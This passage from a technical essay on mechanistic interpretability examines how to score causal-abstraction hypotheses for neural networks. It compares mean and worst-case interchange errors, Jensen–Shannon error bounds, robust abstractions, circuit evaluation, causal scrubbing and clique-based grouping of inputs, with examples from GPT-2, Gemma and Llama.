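The failure is even clearer in the second row when q is small. A source with o₁ and o₂ true and o₃ false fails on every base where o₁ ∧ o₂ is false, which is 95 per cent of bases. The third row hides the failure again, because most sources that set o₅ to true do so through o₃, and the rare one that doesn't barely affects the average. For a heated room, averaging is meant to discount rare cases. But in the network, the rare source is an ordinary input that a user could type, so the argument from the ideal gas law applies only if the researcher has a reason to leave such inputs out.

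### Errors that add up

The researcher chooses the distance d in these formulas. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object that the researcher must then decide how much each high-level variable matters just after inventing it. They also want errors to accumulate predictably when someone simplifies a model in several stages, and they show that a common measure of disagreement does not have this property.

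In Rischel and Weichwald's example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. One simplification ignores the second air conditioner, and a further one ignores both. With both machines at their highest setting, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second. The divergence between the original and the final model is 1.52, well above the sum of the two, 0.61. The original predicts a temperature above the lowest value in 39 per cent of cases, and the final model does so in 0.01 per cent. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the total divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence at each step is arbitrarily small.

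Their alternative is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If a fair coin flip decides which of two distributions a value is drawn from, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information the value gives about the flip, and the distance is the square root of the divergence. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and at most 1. The error of an abstraction is the largest such distance over all sets of high-level variables and all values an intervention could give them. For the air conditioners, the two steps have distances of 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined distance is 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42.

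The proof that errors always add up in this way relies on two properties of the distance. First, it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two models is at most the sum of their distances to a middle model. Second, processing two distributions in the same way, for instance by translating both into coarser variables, never increases the distance between them. For any intervention on the coarsest model, translated down to the more detailed models, replacing the detailed model with the middle one adds at most the first error, and replacing the middle one with the coarsest adds at most the second.

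This argument also depends on taking the maximum, because the first error has to cover whatever interventions on the middle model the coarsest model calls for. An average over some other set of interventions might give those almost no weight, and then it would not bound the error on them. Beckers and colleagues obtain a weaker result for distances the researcher chooses. An approximation's error α carries over unchanged if the approximation comes after an exact abstraction, but may grow by a factor of k if it comes before, where k depends on how much the translation stretches distances.

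Zennaro and his collaborators use the same measure, which Rischel introduced in 2020, and call it interventional consistency error. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz et al., 2023) defines it as the largest error over all interventional distributions and uses it to learn abstractions, including one that relates battery-manufacturing experiments from different laboratories.

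*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) gives a small example. In a detailed model, the probability of cancer is 0.12 for people made not to smoke and 0.62 for people made to smoke. In a simplified model, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.70. The distance between the models is about 0.077 for non-smokers and 0.060 for smokers, so the error is the larger value, 0.077. Both probabilities are off by eight percentage points, but the distance is larger for non-smokers because it gives the same gap more weight near zero.

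A trivial model can get a perfect score on this measure. If it merges every variable of the detailed model into one variable with only one possible value, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening, so the error is zero. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) compares such a model with a sensible two-variable summary of smoking and health. The summary has an error of about 0.385, so a search for the lowest error would choose the trivial model, even though it carries no information.

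The 2022 remedy adds a penalty for lost information, which measures how well one can reconstruct the original distribution from the simplified model. The smoking model that matches the original probabilities exactly has a consistency error of zero but an information loss of about 0.44. The 2023 paper adds measures that translate the coarse result back to the detailed level and compare it with the detailed result. These measures are not automatically zero for the one-value model.

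Interchange tests partly protect against this, because the network's answers keep their meaning and a model with only one answer would mismatch most of them. But a less extreme case, an "algorithm" that is only a table from inputs to outputs, still passes. It has no intermediate variables to swap, so its worst-case error is zero on a network that answers correctly.

### The worst distribution of inputs

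A researcher can also take a mean over individual inputs and a maximum over the distributions they might come from. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, call a distribution over the exogenous variables an environment. Their abstraction error has two separate slots for aggregation:

$$e_\tau=\mathop{g}_{\rho\in A}\ \mathop{h}_{\iota\sim q}\big[\,e_\tau^{\rho,\iota}\,\big]$$

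The term in brackets is the error for one environment ρ and one intervention ι. The operator h combines the errors over interventions, and g combines the results over the set A of relevant environments. The interventions follow a distribution q, which is unrelated to the q of the three-bit example. Earlier methods mostly fixed the environment and took either the mean or the maximum over interventions. Felekis and colleagues take the maximum over environments and the mean over interventions, partly because this is easier to compute.

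In the three-bit example, the share q of inputs with o₁ ∧ o₂ true depends on the environment. The mean error is q(1 − q), which is 0.048 at q = 0.05. If the set of environments includes every q up to ½, the largest mean error is 0.25, and a researcher can no longer improve the score by choosing a convenient dataset from that set. The 0.25 is still well below the 0.95 obtained by taking the worst source.

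Their set of environments is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution that one can reach by shifting the observed data by no more than a given average amount. With a radius of zero, only the observed environment counts, and as the radius grows the requirement approaches consistency in every environment. An algorithm then alternates between finding the worst shift inside the ball and adjusting the abstraction to reduce the resulting error. For a linear abstraction T, they prove that the worst-case expected squared error is at most

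$$\mathbb{E}_{\iota}\Big[\big(r_h+\lVert Z_T^{\iota}(0)\rVert+r_\ell\lVert T\rVert\big)^2\Big]$$

where Z is the mismatch on the unshifted data, and r_h and r_ℓ are the permitted shifts in the high-level and low-level models. The size of T multiplies the low-level shift, so an abstraction with large weights is more fragile.

They also prove that a large enough ball contains the true environment with high probability, but with N samples in d > 2 dimensions, the required radius shrinks only as N^(−1/d). For a layer of GPT-2 with 768 numbers per word position, halving the radius would take 2⁷⁶⁸ times as much data. In practice, people choose the radius by judging which shifts to guard against.

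On clean data from two linear test problems, the robust method did slightly worse than a method that ignores shifts, but it overtook that method as the noise increased. On a battery-manufacturing dataset with every sample corrupted, the robust method had an average error of 297 against 320 for the best alternative, a small gap given standard deviations of about 150. The gap was clear on coloured images of digits, at 215 against 471. These test scores are means over environments and interventions, so they show that training against the worst case improved average performance under noise, but they don't measure the worst error.

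### Circuits under a million swaps

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso brought worst-case testing to language models in 2024. They took three circuits from the literature. A circuit is the part of a network that supposedly does a task, and the claim behind it is that the rest doesn't matter. Their test therefore swaps the unmapped variables. The network runs on a clean input while every connection outside the circuit carries the value it has on a second, corrupted input, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full network's prediction and the circuit's.

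One circuit is the GPT-2 algorithm for sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Another, also in GPT-2, completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, in a small four-layer model, predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function. For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs and ran all million combinations. The original studies had paired inputs more strictly, for example by requiring both sentences in the names task to mention the same place and object. They argue that free pairing is fair because places and objects play no role in the published explanation. They also report results for a million pairs matched in the original way.

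| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Parameter name | free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Names | free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Later year | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Parameter name | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Names | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |

The later-year circuit performed best. Even on its ten worst free pairs, its most likely answer matched the full network's. In those pairs, the clean year is late in its century, so few completions are right, while the corrupted year ends in 01, so nearly all are right. The divergence is large because the correct predictions for the two inputs are very different, which need not indicate a fault in the circuit.

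The other two circuits failed on ordinary sentences. In the worst pair for the names task, Sean gives a basketball to someone, and the full network predicts "Tiffany" but the circuit's top answer is "them". The experimenters suspect that components outside the circuit become active around romantic objects, because the circuit does especially badly on kisses and necklaces when they group the results by object. Six of the ten worst free pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four, including the worst, involve a basketball. For the parameter-name circuit, seven of the ten worst free pairs share the same corrupted input, whose parameter "file" shows up in the answer.

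In this experiment, the mean and the largest error rank the three circuits in the same order within each kind of pairing, but that order depends on which swaps the pairing permits. The names circuit is the worst of the three with free pairs, and the parameter-name circuit is the worst with matched pairs. The largest error also shows how uneven the errors are, which the mean alone does not. With matched pairs, the names circuit's mean error is 0.59, but its largest error is 15 times that.

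### Bounding a maximum that sampling cannot find

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* draws pairs of inputs at random and reports the largest error, rather than searching for bad inputs as its title suggests. Its maximum is therefore only a lower bound on the true one, and even a million draws would miss a rare enough failure. Critics of worst-case scores can fairly say that the reported maximum depends on how many pairs the experimenter sampled.

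uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's answer is to report high percentiles too. Unlike a maximum, a percentile has a sampling guarantee: among 1,049 independent pairs, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95 per cent probability. The worst 1 per cent stays unbounded, so this is a compromise between the mean and the maximum.

Another approach is to bound the maximum from above and below. Ladner and Althoff (2026) do this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* for replacement networks, which are simpler networks trained to imitate one layer of a language model so that researchers can read off its features. They build a continuous region around each test sentence that contains the layer's activations when synonyms replace some of the words. An attack searches the region for the largest mismatch between the layer and its replacement, and the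 largest one it finds is a lower bound. A formal verifier, which computes with whole regions instead of single points, proves an upper bound.

In GPT-2, both the verified upper bound on the largest error and the lower bound from the attack rise in later layers. The lower bound comes from actual mismatches, so the rise cannot be due only to a loose upper bound. Training the replacement network with the verified bound in its objective cut that bound by about 90 per cent at one layer.

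In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ. One version checks all inputs in a region. Another fixes the input and checks every value that the parts outside the circuit can take on inputs from the region, which makes it a worst-case form of the swaps in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They find that circuits chosen by sampling stop agreeing with the network under even infinitesimal perturbations, while their own circuits come with a proof that the outputs stay within δ.

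These methods are still far from the setting of most interchange scores. Hadad and colleagues tested small vision models. Ladner and Althoff work one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model, so their bound does not show how an error affects the final answer. Both methods verify only continuous regions around chosen inputs, so they would miss a failure on an entirely different kind of sentence.

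### When one odd input sets the score

The other common complaint is that a maximum reflects only one case. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes an argument that supports this complaint. A circuit may agree with the full network on one input by coincidence while computing a very different function, and adding more of the network to the circuit can increase the error on that input even as the circuit's overall function gets closer to the network's. Error on a single input is therefore a poor guide to whether two models share an algorithm.

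A small maximum error means that the error is small on every permitted pair, so a chance match on one pair cannot produce it. A large maximum shows that the explanation fails on at least one pair, but not how often or why. If the score records only match or mismatch, the maximum also doesn't show how badly the explanation fails.

The input with the largest error may be one that the network itself gets wrong. Alpaca got 15 per cent of the price questions wrong, so an algorithm that does the task perfectly has a worst-case error of 1 even before any swap. Ladner and Althoff had a related problem. Even after their training, only two or three of a replacement network's top 20 features provably survived a change of synonyms. They attributed this to the language model itself, which changed its prediction for 21 per cent of sentences when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

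A researcher can respond by using a graded error, reporting the threshold version with β, or examining the worst cases for a common cause, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did with the word "file". The researcher can also narrow the set of permitted interventions, provided they state the restriction before looking at the errors. A restriction chosen afterwards can remove the odd input from the test. Whether the set should include internal states that no real input produces is a separate dispute.

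Widening the set of interventions can also make the chosen abstraction less accurate on the interventions of interest. In their 2023 study of consistency and information loss, Zennaro and colleagues chose among candidate abstractions of a lung-cancer model by minimising the largest error over different sets of interventions. They then checked predictions of cancer under three settings of an environmental variable, for which the simplified model gave probabilities of 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655. Errors reached 0.28 for the abstraction chosen with the broadest set and 0.18 for the one chosen with a set limited to direct causes. The abstraction chosen with the broad set was a compromise among many interventions, most of which did not interest the experimenters.

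## Choosing pairs on which the rival hypotheses disagree

The mean and the maximum both combine errors over a given set of pairs. Another approach is to choose pairs on which the candidate algorithms predict different outputs. If they all predict the same output on a pair, the result may count against all of them, but it cannot favour one over another.

This limits how far apart the scores of two hypotheses can be. Let H and H′ be two algorithms that researchers test at the same site of the same network. Where they predict the same output, either both match the network or neither does. Only the other pairs can separate their scores, so

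$$\big|\,\mathrm{IIA}(H)-\mathrm{IIA}(H')\,\big|\;\le\;P\big(H\text{ and }H'\text{ predict different outputs}\big)$$

In the three-bit example, the o₅ and o₃ hypotheses disagree on twelve of the 64 pairs. On the skewed dataset they disagree on 4.75 per cent of pairs, so their scores could not differ by more than five points for any network. On a test made only of the twelve pairs, their scores would be 0 and 1.

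### Scoring changed and unchanged pairs separately

Any hypothesis about a site has at least one rival, which is that the site plays no part and a swap there doesn't change the base answer. The two disagree on exactly the changed pairs, where the hypothesis predicts an answer other than the base answer.

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, design their test sets with this rival in mind. PLOT is a method for finding the site that carries each variable. It records how swapping each variable changes the algorithm's output and how swapping each site changes the network's output, then matches variables to sites with similar effects. To test a match, they build two sets of pairs for each variable, one where base and source have different values of the variable, so the swap should have an effect, and one where the values are the same, so it should have none. They score the sets separately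 because a method that has found nothing can still do well on a mixture of mostly pairs where the swap should have no effect.

The 64 pairs of the three-bit example show the effect. The hypothesis under test is again that the site carries o₅.

| What the swap does in the network | All 64 pairs | 30 changed pairs | 34 unchanged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Flips the answer every time | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0 |
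| Replaces o₃ only | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Replaces o₅ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An alignment that swaps nothing is easy to detect from its separate scores of 0 and 1, whatever the share of unchanged pairs in the dataset. Separate scores are less useful for detecting the site that carries only o₃, because its scores of 0.70 and 0.91 both seem fairly good.

Unchanged pairs can also make up most of a real test set. In one of Chang and colleagues' experiments, a small recurrent network adds two four-bit numbers without error, and the variables are the carries. The source changes the first carry in only 417 of the 1,664 test pairs. A swap with no effect would therefore agree with the algorithm on the other 1,247 pairs, or 75 per cent. For the third carry, it would agree on 58 per cent. Chang and colleagues give the changed and unchanged sets equal weight, which lowers both figures to 50 per cent.

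They sort pairs by whether the variable changes, rather than by whether the output does. In their tasks, changing the variable always changes the output, but this does not hold in general. In the three-bit example, o₃ differs between base and source in 32 pairs, but in 8 of these o₁ ∧ o₂ is true in the base, so the output stays true. A swap with no effect would therefore score 0.25 on those 32 pairs.

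For the sentences about Mary and John, the MIB benchmark defines one variable for the position of the repeated name and another for which name it is. Muratore and Mathis found that making no intervention scores 33.3 per cent for the position and 100 per cent for the name, because swapping the name does not change which answer is right. MIB avoids this problem by measuring how strongly the network and the algorithm each prefer one answer to the other, and reporting the mean squared error between them. For the name variable, making no intervention gives an error of 5.39 and a random subspace gives 3.69, while trained alignments range from 2.08 to 3.26. A graded similarity function can therefore provide some information even from pairs on which the predicted answers are all the same.

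### Separating one variable from another

A swap can also transfer more than the intended variable. In MIB's multiple-choice task, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. A site that carries the letter is easy to mistake for one that carries the position. Mueller and colleagues construct sources for this task by moving the right answer to another position, replacing the option letters, or doing both. They use the same sources for both variables, and the expected answer depends on which variable the experimenter swaps.

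In Chang and colleagues' example of this format, the base question is what colour a banana is. The options are A red, B blue, C yellow and D green, so the answer is C.

| Options in the source | Source's answer | Expected if the site carries the position | Expected if the site carries the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A green, B yellow, C red, D blue | B | B | B |
| H red, T blue, P yellow, X green | P | C | P |
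| H green, T yellow, P red, X blue | T | B | T |

Sources that only reorder the colours cannot separate the two hypotheses. If every prompt in a dataset used the letters A to D in that order, no random sample of pairs, however large, would separate them either. Mueller and colleagues warn more generally that naive sampling of sources can leave out crucial settings.

Muratore and Mathis trained three alignments for the position variable in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each with a different method, and report separate scores for each kind of source. All three alignments scored 100 per cent with reordered sources. They scored between 81 and 91 per cent with new letters, and between 79 and 86 per cent with both changes. If the test had used only reordered sources, all three would have appeared perfect.

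Pairs in which only the letters change also determine the baseline for the position variable, which is the score of a swap with no effect. The position stays the same in those pairs, so such a swap passes them and fails the rest. Muratore and Mathis measured this baseline at 33.3 per cent when each kind of source counts equally. It can hide a complete failure. When Chang and colleagues used a stricter form of their matching step, it placed the position variable in layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B in all five runs, and swaps there scored 0.000 on changed pairs. If those swaps had no effect, they would have scored about a third on MIB's mixture.

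However, Chang and colleagues use only changed pairs in their multiple-choice test, 200 for each variable. For the position variable, this removes sources that change only the letters, one of the two kinds of source that separate position from letter. The test still rules out a site that does nothing, but it is less able to rule out a site that carries the letter.

RAVEL, a benchmark of questions about cities, applies the same idea to several attributes of one thing. As Muratore and Mathis describe it, a method has to change one attribute, such as the continent, while leaving the country and language alone. Suppose the base is about Nagoya, the source is about Cairo, and the experimenter swaps in the source's continent. The answer to a question about the continent should become Africa, while the answer to a question about the language should still be Japanese.

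A single score can blur these two requirements. Muratore and Mathis follow the published protocol, in which half of the test pairs ask about the swapped attribute. In Gemma-2-2B, copying the whole activation vector scored 48 per cent for continent, 49 for country and 45 for language, averaged over layers. A random subspace scored 61, 50 and 55, and DAS scored 75, 57 and 62. One would expect a full copy to change the swapped attribute but also disturb the others, and a random subspace to change nothing. Both score near one half, so distinguishing these failures requires separate scores for questions about the swapped attribute and questions about the others.

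### Deriving the swaps from the hypothesis

Choosing sources like MIB's requires someone to think of the rival hypotheses. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead gives a general rule for choosing swaps. It treats an interpretability hypothesis as a claim about which activations can be resampled without changing behaviour, then resamples them to check.

The procedure works backwards from the output:

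1. Draw an input x from the dataset and assign it to the output.
2. For each part of the network that the hypothesis says feeds into the output, draw another input x′ on which the hypothesis gives that part the same value as on x.
3. Repeat the step for the parts that feed into that one, now matching their values on x′, until the process reaches the network's input.
4. For every part that the hypothesis says is irrelevant, draw any input at all.
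5. Run the network with the activations from these inputs and compare its average behaviour with the original.

The rule keeps every part's inputs realistic. Drawing x from the dataset amounts to drawing a value v with its normal frequency, and x′ is then a random input with that value. The overall probability of drawing x′ is

$$\sum_v P(v)\,P(x'\mid v)=P(x')$$

which is its ordinary probability in the dataset. The argument repeats at each step backwards. As a result, the variables that feed into any one step of the proposed algorithm keep the joint distribution they have on normal inputs.

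The rule also makes the number of permitted swaps depend on the hypothesis. For a single site in the three-bit example, it permits any source that gives the site's variable the same value as the base does.

| What the hypothesis says the site carries | Permitted pairs out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 64 |
| o₃ | 32 |
| o₅ | 34 |
| All three bits | 8 |

For the o₅ hypothesis, these are the 34 unchanged pairs. Causal scrubbing never makes a swap that should alter the output, so it can show that a site matters only by resampling everything else. Suppose the hypothesis says that the site carries the finished answer and the rest of the network is irrelevant. The experimenter then fills the site from a source with the same o₅ as the base, and the rest from a third input chosen at random. The network outputs (o₁ ∧ o₂ of the third input) ∨ (o₃ of the source). This matches the base's answer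 81 per cent of the time, the same as the IIA, because the run is an ordinary interchange with the third input as its base.

Whether causal scrubbing detects the 19 per cent of errors depends on which average the experimenter compares. The network answers "true" on 62.5 per cent of both normal inputs and scrubbed runs, because wrong answers in the two directions cancel exactly. The false hypothesis therefore passes if the experimenter compares average outputs, but comparing accuracy reveals the errors, since scrubbing lowers it from 100 to 81 per cent.

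A hypothesis that every part of the network matters and carries the whole input always passes, whatever the network computes. The only permitted source for a base is the base itself, so each swap puts back the activations that were already there and the output cannot change. The one-value model did the opposite, getting a perfect consistency error by carrying no information. An interchange test is harder to satisfy in this way because it also uses sources that should change the output. If the claim is that the site passes the whole input on to the output, a swap should produce the source's answer, and the site that carries only o₃ would score 0.81.

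Defenders of causal scrubbing can reply that it tests whether an explanation is right to omit what it omits, and that whether it omits enough to be useful is a separate question. This is reasonable, but it means that readers can learn little from a high scrubbing score unless they also know how many swaps the hypothesis permitted.

### What hand-picked pairs leave out

Critics can object that choosing the pairs builds the researcher's expectations into the score, because the chosen pairs may separate only the rivals that the researcher thought of. For example, o₃ is false in the source in all twelve pairs that distinguish o₃ from o₅. Suppose a swap erased o₃ by setting it to false, whatever the source contained. The output would then be o₁ ∧ o₂ of the base, which is what the o₃ hypothesis predicts on those twelve pairs. The erasure hypothesis would therefore score 1 on them, like the o₃ hypothesis,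 even though the two disagree on 24 of the 64 pairs.

Another objection is that the score no longer estimates ordinary behaviour. On the twelve pairs, the o₅ hypothesis scores 0, which would be a poor guide to how often it predicts the network correctly. But researchers can recover the average if they know how common each kind of pair is:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\sum_k P(k)\,\mathrm{IIA}_k$$

Here k is a kind of pair and IIA_k is the score on it. With fair bits, the twelve pairs have a total weight of 12/64 and the others score 1, which gives 0.81 again. The overall score can therefore be recovered from the scores by kind, provided that the kinds cover every pair and their frequencies have been measured. It is unclear what the ordinary frequency would be for artificial sources, such as a banana question with new option letters.

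One comparison suggests that the ranking of methods could depend on the pairs, but the result may have little to do with how the pairs were chosen. Muratore and Mathis tested their science-question alignments on MIB's constructed pairs and on 589 pairs of ordinary held-out questions. On MIB's pairs, the alignments trained on correct answers scored 71.5 per cent, against 70.0 for those trained on Gemma's own probabilities. On the ordinary pairs the order reversed, with scores of 92.4 and 94.8 per cent respectively. The lead on MIB's pairs is about as large as the variation between training runs. The two tests also define success differently, since MIB counts the correct answer and the other test counts whatever answer Gemma itself gives to the source question.

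### Pairs for training and pairs for testing

Researchers use pairs both to train an alignment and to test it, and designed pairs may be more useful for one purpose than for the other. Muratore and Mathis examined how useful they are for training. They trained alignments for the position variable at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, independently varying how they paired bases with sources and what they trained the network to output after the swap. The target was either the answer that the algorithm predicts or the model's own probabilities on the source prompt, carried over to the base's options. They kept the amount of training the same for each comparison, and every score is a mean over three runs.

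| Training pairs | Target from the model | Target from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| MIB's designed pairs | 89.94 | 91.40 |
| The same prompts with the sources shuffled | 89.87 | 90.06 |

Shuffling which source went with which base lowered the score by 0.07 points with one target and 1.34 with the other. The test had 122 pairs, so each pair counts for about 0.8 points, and even the larger drop is fewer than two pairs.

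The variety of sources mattered more. When Muratore and Mathis drew sources only from the 108 prompts that served as bases, the score with the model's own target dropped to 84.24. It recovered to 90.84 when they paired prompts at random from all 383 that the model answered correctly. They conclude that a larger pool of sources makes up for not having designed pairs.

This result does not extend to testing, because they scored every alignment on MIB's own pairs. The experiment shows that training on random pairs can produce an alignment that passes a designed test, but not that a random test would have told good alignments from bad ones. The perfect scores on reordered sources suggest that some random tests would not. More data also helps less in testing than in training, where an alignment can keep improving on the few informative pairs after it has learned the easy ones. A larger sample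 of random test pairs makes the scores more precise, but the gap between two rivals' scores still cannot exceed the share of pairs on which the rivals disagree.

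## Reporting the inputs on which an explanation holds

Separate scores for different kinds of pair are informative only if researchers choose the right kinds. Some researchers instead use the swap results to group the inputs. They run every swap among a sample of inputs, look for a set on which the algorithm and the network agree, and report that set in place of an imperfect score. For example, they might replace an IIA of 0.81 with the claim that the explanation is exact when o₁ ∧ o₂ is false.

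### Sets of inputs that agree under every swap

Li and colleagues define these sets with a graph in which each input is a node. An edge joins two inputs if the network matches the algorithm both when the first is the source and the second is the base, and when the roles are reversed. If the algorithm has several variables, this must hold for all of them. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge. Every swap within a clique succeeds, so the explanation is exact for those inputs, as far as outputs can show.

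For the false o₅ hypothesis in the three-bit example, the eight inputs form 28 pairs, of which 19 have an edge. The largest clique consists of the six inputs on which o₁ ∧ o₂ is false.

The size of the largest clique depends on how the failures are arranged as well as how many there are. In a graph with n nodes, where each pair has an edge with probability p independently of the others, the expected number of cliques of size k is

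$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^{\,k(k-1)/2}$$

In a set of 1,000 inputs with the same proportions as the eight, about 72 per cent of pairs have an edge, and the largest clique has 750 members. If the same number of edges were placed at random, the largest clique would almost certainly have fewer than 30. A large clique is good evidence that the failures follow a pattern. But the criterion is strict when failures are scattered. With edges on a random 98 per cent of pairs, the largest clique would contain only about 230 of the 1,000 inputs, even though the explanation works for almost every pair.

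### The first uses of cliques

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) applied the idea to a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ by one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. "She saw a pug" entails "She saw a dog", and adding "not" to both reverses the direction of entailment. The proposed algorithm stores the relation between the two words, then reverses it if the sentences contain "not".

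The experimenters considered 36 internal vectors that might hold the relation. They ran a random sample of swaps at each and chose the vector whose graph was most clustered. They then ran about 7 million swaps at that vector, one for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples. Finding the largest clique in a graph is computationally intractable in general, so they used a greedy search that deletes poorly connected examples until only a clique remains. It found four separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together make up about 9 per cent of the dataset.

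Their baseline assumed that each swap made the answer random, so that half of all pairs were joined by an edge. The expected number of cliques with more than 20 members is then below 10⁻⁸. A site that has no effect on the answer is a more demanding baseline, because all the examples with the same word relation would form a clique there, however many there were.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts excluded such cases by requiring at least one changed pair in each clique. This is a strong condition in their task because the relation has only two values and changing it always reverses the answer. Every member of the clique must therefore take part in a swap that should reverse the answer and does. The clique of 98 is also somewhat coherent, since it uses only 13 of the 69 specific words in the dataset. The researchers concluded that BERT partially embeds the algorithm, and left open whether it follows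 the algorithm on larger sets that the search missed.

In 2021 Geiger and colleagues reported clique size as a percentage of their sampled examples for each of 14 intermediate variables in their algorithm. By this measure, BERT had substantial cliques for almost all the variables, while a weaker network with 46 per cent accuracy had much smaller ones. They kept the rule that a clique must contain a changed pair, but it guarantees less here because the variables can take up to seven values and many changes of value leave the answer the same. One changed pair therefore does not show that the other members were tested.

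### Sorting inputs into buckets

Li and colleagues turned the graph into a general procedure:

1. Choose a task the network does reliably, and keep only the inputs it answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate site for a variable with any standard method, such as DAS.
3. Run all the swaps, build the graph and extract a large, densely connected group of inputs, the "target bucket". Repeat on the remaining inputs if more buckets are wanted, and put whatever is left over in a final bucket.
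4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Step 3 relaxes the clique requirement by accepting any group in which at least 98 per cent of pairs have an edge, so a few failures no longer break up an otherwise consistent group. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the density highest. The drawback is that a group of 100 inputs still qualifies if one of them fails with all 99 others.

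The three-bit example comes from Li and colleagues' logic task. A prompt contains six symbols, and o₁, o₂ and o₃ record whether certain symbols match or differ. The fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 small was right 99.7 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues deliberately began with an incomplete hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer, o₅. DAS found a site for o₅ with a nearly perfect IIA at the last position of the prompt, and an earlier site, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

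Bucketing at the earlier site separated inputs where o₁ ∧ o₂ was false, which formed the target bucket, from inputs where it was true. Agreement was high within each bucket and low between them. (In the idealised network of the 64-pair calculation, it is 100 per cent within each group and 50 per cent across.) The researchers took this pattern as a sign that o₅ should be split in two and added o₄ = o₁ ∧ o₂ to the algorithm. DAS then found a nearly perfect site for o₄ and a weaker one in layer 5. Bucketing at the weaker site gave a target bucket in which o₁ was always false, which suggested splitting o₄ into o₁ and o₂.

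Two rounds recovered the whole algorithm from its output alone and distinguished it from (o₁ ∨ o₃) ∧ (o₂ ∨ o₃), a different computation that gives the same answer on every input. A network trained only on inputs and answers could have learned either.

High agreement inside the buckets is weaker evidence than it seems. When o₁ ∧ o₂ is true, o₅ is always true, so the algorithm never predicts a change inside the second bucket, and a site with no effect would also score 100 per cent there. The same problem affects the target bucket in the second round, because if o₁ is false on every input, o₄ is false too, and swapping it does nothing. Only the first target bucket really tests the hypothesis, since the algorithm predicts a change for half of its pairs. Most of the useful information came from failures between buckets, which showed where the hypothesis lacked a distinction. Separate alignment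 searches provided the confirmation, placing o₃ at the first site and o₁ at the second.

### Names in a list and languages of cities

The second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. Each prompt lists ten people filling containers, as in "John fills a cup with beer", and then asks who filled one of them. The hypothesis is that Gemma uses the position of the right group in the list to find the answer. Li and colleagues took 512 prompts that the model answered correctly and, for every pair, copied the whole layer 15 activation vector at the last word from one prompt to the other. Only 24 per cent of pairs had an edge.

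The target bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three groups and the last one, and the other bucket of questions about the six in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by checking each position, and they attribute it to several binding mechanisms working together. The graph showed the same pattern without anyone sorting the prompts by position.

A rule that assigns prompts to the target bucket by position alone selected prompts with an IIA of 90 per cent. Edges join 81 per cent of their pairs, since an edge needs both directions to succeed and 0.9 squared is 0.81. If all ten positions are equally common, pairs within the selected four make up 16 per cent of the total, so the overall density of 24 per cent implies a density of only about 13 per cent among the other pairs. Unlike the second bucket of the logic task, this group tests the hypothesis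 properly, because it covers four positions and the swap should therefore produce a different name in about three quarters of its pairs.

Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation vector into many components, few of which are active at once. This classifier reached an IIA of 98 per cent and a density of 97 per cent. They conclude that Gemma's internal features mark the boundary better than position does. The comparison also depends on how many prompts each classifier admits, because a stricter one can score higher by leaving out doubtful cases.

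The third experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about cities from RAVEL. A variant of DAS searched for a subspace that carries only a city's language. Its IIA on held-out pairs was 14.3 per cent, and about 10 per cent of pairs had an edge. Bucketing produced one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98 per cent. The remaining cities formed a bucket with a very low IIA.

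Li and colleagues rightly treat this as a failed alignment, in which the subspace keeps a few coarse clusters but loses the language attribute as a whole. The evidence may support a worse conclusion, that the subspace has no effect at all. Source and base have the same language within an English-only group, so every swap should leave the answer unchanged. A subspace with no effect would give a clique for each language, with English and Spanish first if they are the most common, and failures everywhere else. The 98 per cent figure therefore does not show that the subspace carries information about English.

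### Assigning different algorithms to different inputs

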